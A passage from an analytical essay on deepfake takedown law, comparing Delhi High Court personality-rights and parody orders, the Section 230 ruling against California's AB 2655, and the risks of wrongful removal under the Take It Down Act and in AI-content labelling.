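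The case does show how far a complainant and a judge can disagree. Chadha complained about 52 items, and the judge took 41 days after the arguments ended to decide that only six should come down. If the 24-hour duty had already applied and Chadha had reported the same items, the platforms would have had a day to remove them all or defend a refusal. If the judge's division were final, removing all 52 would be justified under the earlier threshold rule only if leaving up one of the six were at least 7.7 times as bad as removing one of the other 46. That would be hard to defend when most of the 46 are jokes about a politician changing parties.

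A detector would not have helped with this decision, since at best it could have shown that AI had made all 52. Software that looks for nudity and swearing might have found some of the six, because the judge based his decision on vulgarity. But it would miss a clean, plausible fake of Chadha admitting to a bribe, which could do him much more harm.

### Parody and the other Delhi orders

In November 2025, the Delhi High Court treated parody separately from other content in *Raj Shamani & Anr. versus John Doe/Ashok Kumar & Ors* (CS(COMM) 1233/2025), a case brought by a podcaster with more than 22 million followers. The court gave platforms 72 hours to remove listed links, which included deepfakes, fake endorsements and chatbots that impersonated Shamani. Some videos on his wider list were labelled as parody. Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora thought their makers would have different defences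 from the other defendants, so Shamani would have to bring a separate action over parody, satire and criticism. She postponed the summons to four defendants.

The parody videos therefore stayed up for the time being, but the judge told Google to give Shamani the subscriber details it held on three of the four defendants. Someone who mocks a powerful person anonymously may fear this disclosure more than losing a video.

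It can also be unclear what counts as parody. One YouTube channel had copied the look of Shamani's podcast and used his name with sexually explicit language. His lawyers listed it as "obscene and derogatory". The channel's owner might have called it a crude parody, but the judge ordered the listed material removed without first hearing from the owner.

Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani of the Delhi High Court went further in August 2026, in *Alakh Pandey versus John Doe(s) and Ors*, a case brought by the founder of the education company Physics Wallah. He warned that the personality rights Pandey claimed might be "over broad". He did not want such rights to suppress information about wrongdoing or extinguish caricature and parody as a genre. He therefore limited relief to content that was sexually vulgar, made money from Pandey's personality without permission, or impersonated him. The order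 does not mention AI, but these limits could apply equally to deepfakes.

The day before, the Delhi High Court had told Pandey's lawyers to sort their list and noted that satire and parody might be protected speech. They returned with 56 addresses, including 32 stickers and eight animated images in the vulgar category. The judge accepted that all 56 seemed to fall within his three categories. The order lists the addresses without describing what each item shows, so readers cannot check the sorting.

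Pandey can also act against websites that copy the ones already named in the order. He has to give the internet provider or domain registrar a sworn statement with evidence, and apply to add the new site to the lawsuit. The provider or registrar then checks only whether the site is a mirror, or copy, of a named one. The judge reasoned that Indian law does not let a complainant give intermediaries discretion to block sites, but that they may carry out a technical check. That check compares the new site with one a judge has already ruled on provisionally. When a new deepfake appears, a platform has no earlier ruling on its content to apply.

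The judge saw no real risk that Pandey would misuse this power, since he would be unlikely to block a website he had licensed himself. That reasoning is reasonable for mirror sites, but it would be less reassuring if a complainant could name new items, because he might want to remove lawful criticism he had never licensed.

A week later, in *Janhvi Kapoor versus Ashok Kumar/John Doe and Ors* (2026), the actress asked the same Delhi High Court judge for relief against 6,884 addresses. He refused a blanket order. He ordered the removal of 552 addresses (8%) whose content appeared plainly pornographic or sexually vulgar, and told her lawyers to sort the list into categories. He had not yet ruled on the other 92%, so that figure is not an error rate either.

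Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, welcomes these orders as a sign that judges are starting to separate claims they used to treat as one. But the court is not consistent. The day after the Janhvi Kapoor hearing, another judge granted Khushi Kapoor a general ban on exploiting her name, image and persona, including through AI-generated content. Sourav (2026), in *Delhi HC Grants Ex Parte Injunction*, reports that an order of 30 March 2026 for the preacher Aniruddhacharya covers "unauthorised meme-style content".

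Khushi Kapoor's lawyers asked for the removal of only about 170 addresses. Kumar notes that the same lawyers represented Janhvi Kapoor, and guesses that they shortened the list after seeing the first judge's reaction. If so, complainants list fewer items when they expect somebody to check them. A platform that removes everything it is sent would encourage them to list more.

| Case | What the plaintiff listed | Interim result |
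|---|---|---|
| Shamani, November 2025 | Links in six categories, plus parody videos | Listed links removed; parody sent to a separate action |
| Chadha, July 2026 | 52 documents | Six removed |
| Pandey, August 2026 | 56 addresses, after sorting | All removed |
| Janhvi Kapoor, August 2026 | 6,884 addresses | 552 removed; the rest to be sorted |
| Khushi Kapoor, August 2026 | About 170 addresses | Specified addresses removed, with a general ban |

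Pike's fraudulent advertisement would be removed under the Pandey order's limits, because it impersonates her for money. The comedian's sketch should be safe, although the order does not explain whether earning advertising revenue from the sketch would count as "monetising" her personality. The warning about suppressing information on wrongdoing might help the person who filmed the corridor recording, but a judge would still have to find out whether the recording was real.

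### The challenge to California's AB 2655

California's AB 2655, passed in 2024, covered deceptive election deepfakes on platforms with at least a million users in the state. If someone reported a fake likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances in the 120 days before an election, the platform had 72 hours to remove it. The platform also had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify such content, and to remove identical or substantially similar versions of anything it had already removed. Other deceptive content needed a label. Because a report started the process, the law did not require platforms to run a detector on every upload.

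The law exempted satire and parody but did not define them. Candidates and officials could sue to have an item removed, but the law gave no equivalent right to someone whose video a platform had wrongly removed.

X Corp. and the video platform Rumble challenged AB 2655, and Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 is a federal statute that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Mendez's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars California from enforcing any part of its law against the two companies. Courthouse News reports that he saw no need to rule on their free-speech arguments.

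The judgment rests on Section 230 overriding the state law, not on a finding that the law would have removed too much satire. Another state law with the same duties would probably face the same objection even if platforms could enforce it perfectly. Section 230 does not override later federal laws in this way, so the ruling does not put the Take It Down Act at risk.

Nine days later, Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2839, on free-speech grounds. The law allowed lawsuits against people who shared deceptive election content and protected satirists only if they labelled their deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that the judge thought the state could protect elections with less restrictive measures. In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's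 election deepfake law, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

California appealed the AB 2655 ruling, arguing that the law leaves platforms no editorial discretion because they must remove or label any reported item that meets the definition. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) replies that somebody still has to decide whether an item meets the definition. The brief quotes a state legislative committee, which anticipated that a platform would have to know who was running for office, when the election was, and whether the candidate had really said the words. At least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 election cycle.

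One of X Corp.'s examples is a video in which an AI-made Kamala Harris calls herself a "diversity hire". Its creator had labelled it a parody, but California's governor said such a video should be illegal. When the judge considered AB 2839, which had a nearly identical definition of deceptive content, the state's lawyers would say only that people could argue either way about the video. If the state's own lawyers cannot classify a video after months of preparation, a reviewer with 72 hours will sometimes misclassify it.

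In another example, a campaign account posted a real clip of JD Vance saying that the accusation of being anti-union sometimes fits Republicans, but cut it just before he added "but not me and not Donald Trump". The edit reversed what he meant about himself, but a perfect detector would not flag the clip as AI-made.

X Corp. has an interest in choosing difficult cases, and its brief does not show that any platform removed these items under AB 2655. The items show where platforms would be likely to make mistakes, but not how often.

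### Predictions of abuse under the Take It Down Act

Forecasts of wrongful removals under the Take It Down Act are also easier to find than recorded cases. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a law firm's guide from July, identifies an ambiguity that could lead to them. Platforms must act on a "valid request", but the Act does not clearly explain what makes one valid. If a request only needs to contain the required information, a complete but false one would be enough. If the image also has to be unlawful, the platform must investigate consent within 48 hours, perhaps with two people giving opposite accounts. ZwillGen thinks that under the first reading, platforms may feel compelled to remove images they cannot verify, but it gives no example of one doing so.

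There seems to be no publicly documented wrongful removal under the Act so far. This is weak evidence that such removals are rare, because uploaders may never learn of them, and a person who consented to an intimate image may not want to discuss its removal in public.

India's three-hour rule can hide mistakes in the same way, but those mistakes would usually come from the court or official who ordered the removal, not from a detector.

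Someone who wants an image removed could falsely claim to appear in it, much as people have used false copyright notices to suppress material. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) records that a false notice briefly suppressed an article about a search-marketing firm. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a lawsuit that accuses a publisher of dog photo books of hiring someone to send false notices to Meta against a rival. The contractor allegedly offered to withdraw them if the rival took its pages offline for 30 hours, so that he could collect his fee. The lawsuit's claims remain allegations, and neither case involves synthetic media.

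### Recorded errors and their causes

The best-known wrong labels on real photographs came from metadata. When Instagram labeled photographs "Made with AI" in 2024, it relied partly on markers that editing software had stored in the files. Meta acknowledged that July that even minor retouching could add such a marker, and changed the label to "AI info". A better detector of synthetic images would not have prevented these errors, because Meta treated accurate records of small edits as evidence that the photographs were made with AI.

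China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, could make detector errors easier to recognise. A platform first checks an item's metadata for an AI marker. If it finds none but the uploader declares the item synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If there is neither a marker nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of synthesis, it labels the item as suspected AI content. A researcher who found the "suspected" label on an authentic video would therefore have good reason to blame the platform's detection. With an ordinary AI label, the researcher would have to find out whether a marker, a declaration or a detector had triggered it.

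The table sorts the main cases from this and earlier sections by cause.

| Case | Error | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs on Instagram, 2024 | Labelled "Made with AI" | Metadata from editing tools |
| Satirical or commercial post with an AI-made Sadhguru on X, 2025 | Possibly a wrongful removal | A complaint in a lawsuit |
| Fake nudes in the audit of X, 2024 | 25 reported posts left up | X's handling of complaints |
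| Fake Ronaldo advertisement, 2025 ruling | Left up after more than 50 reports | Ordinary reviewers could not enforce the rule |
| Fake video of a Scottish councillor, 2025–2026 | Left up through two appeals | Meta's systems sent it to no human reviewer |

None of these cases clearly involves a platform removing an authentic recording because a detector mistook it for a deepfake. The closest is the altered photograph of a real protest in Tehran. A detector could have correctly flagged the photograph as altered while viewers wrongly concluded that the protest wasn't real.

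Even so, wrongful removals caused by detectors may not be rare. The person who filmed Pike would not see the detector's score or know whether an employee had watched the recording. Even if a journalist proved the recording was real, they would probably report a wrongful removal without establishing its cause. Errors caused by metadata are easier to trace because photographers can inspect their own files.

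Failures to remove are easier to document than wrongful removals, because the fake stays online where anyone can check it, and the person it shows has a reason to complain. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission runs a website where victims can report platforms that ignored a valid request or never set up a way to make one, according to the National Law Review. The Take It Down Act sets up no similar channel for people whose lawful images a platform has removed. As these reports accumulate, the public record may therefore make failures to remove look more common relative to wrongful removals than they are.
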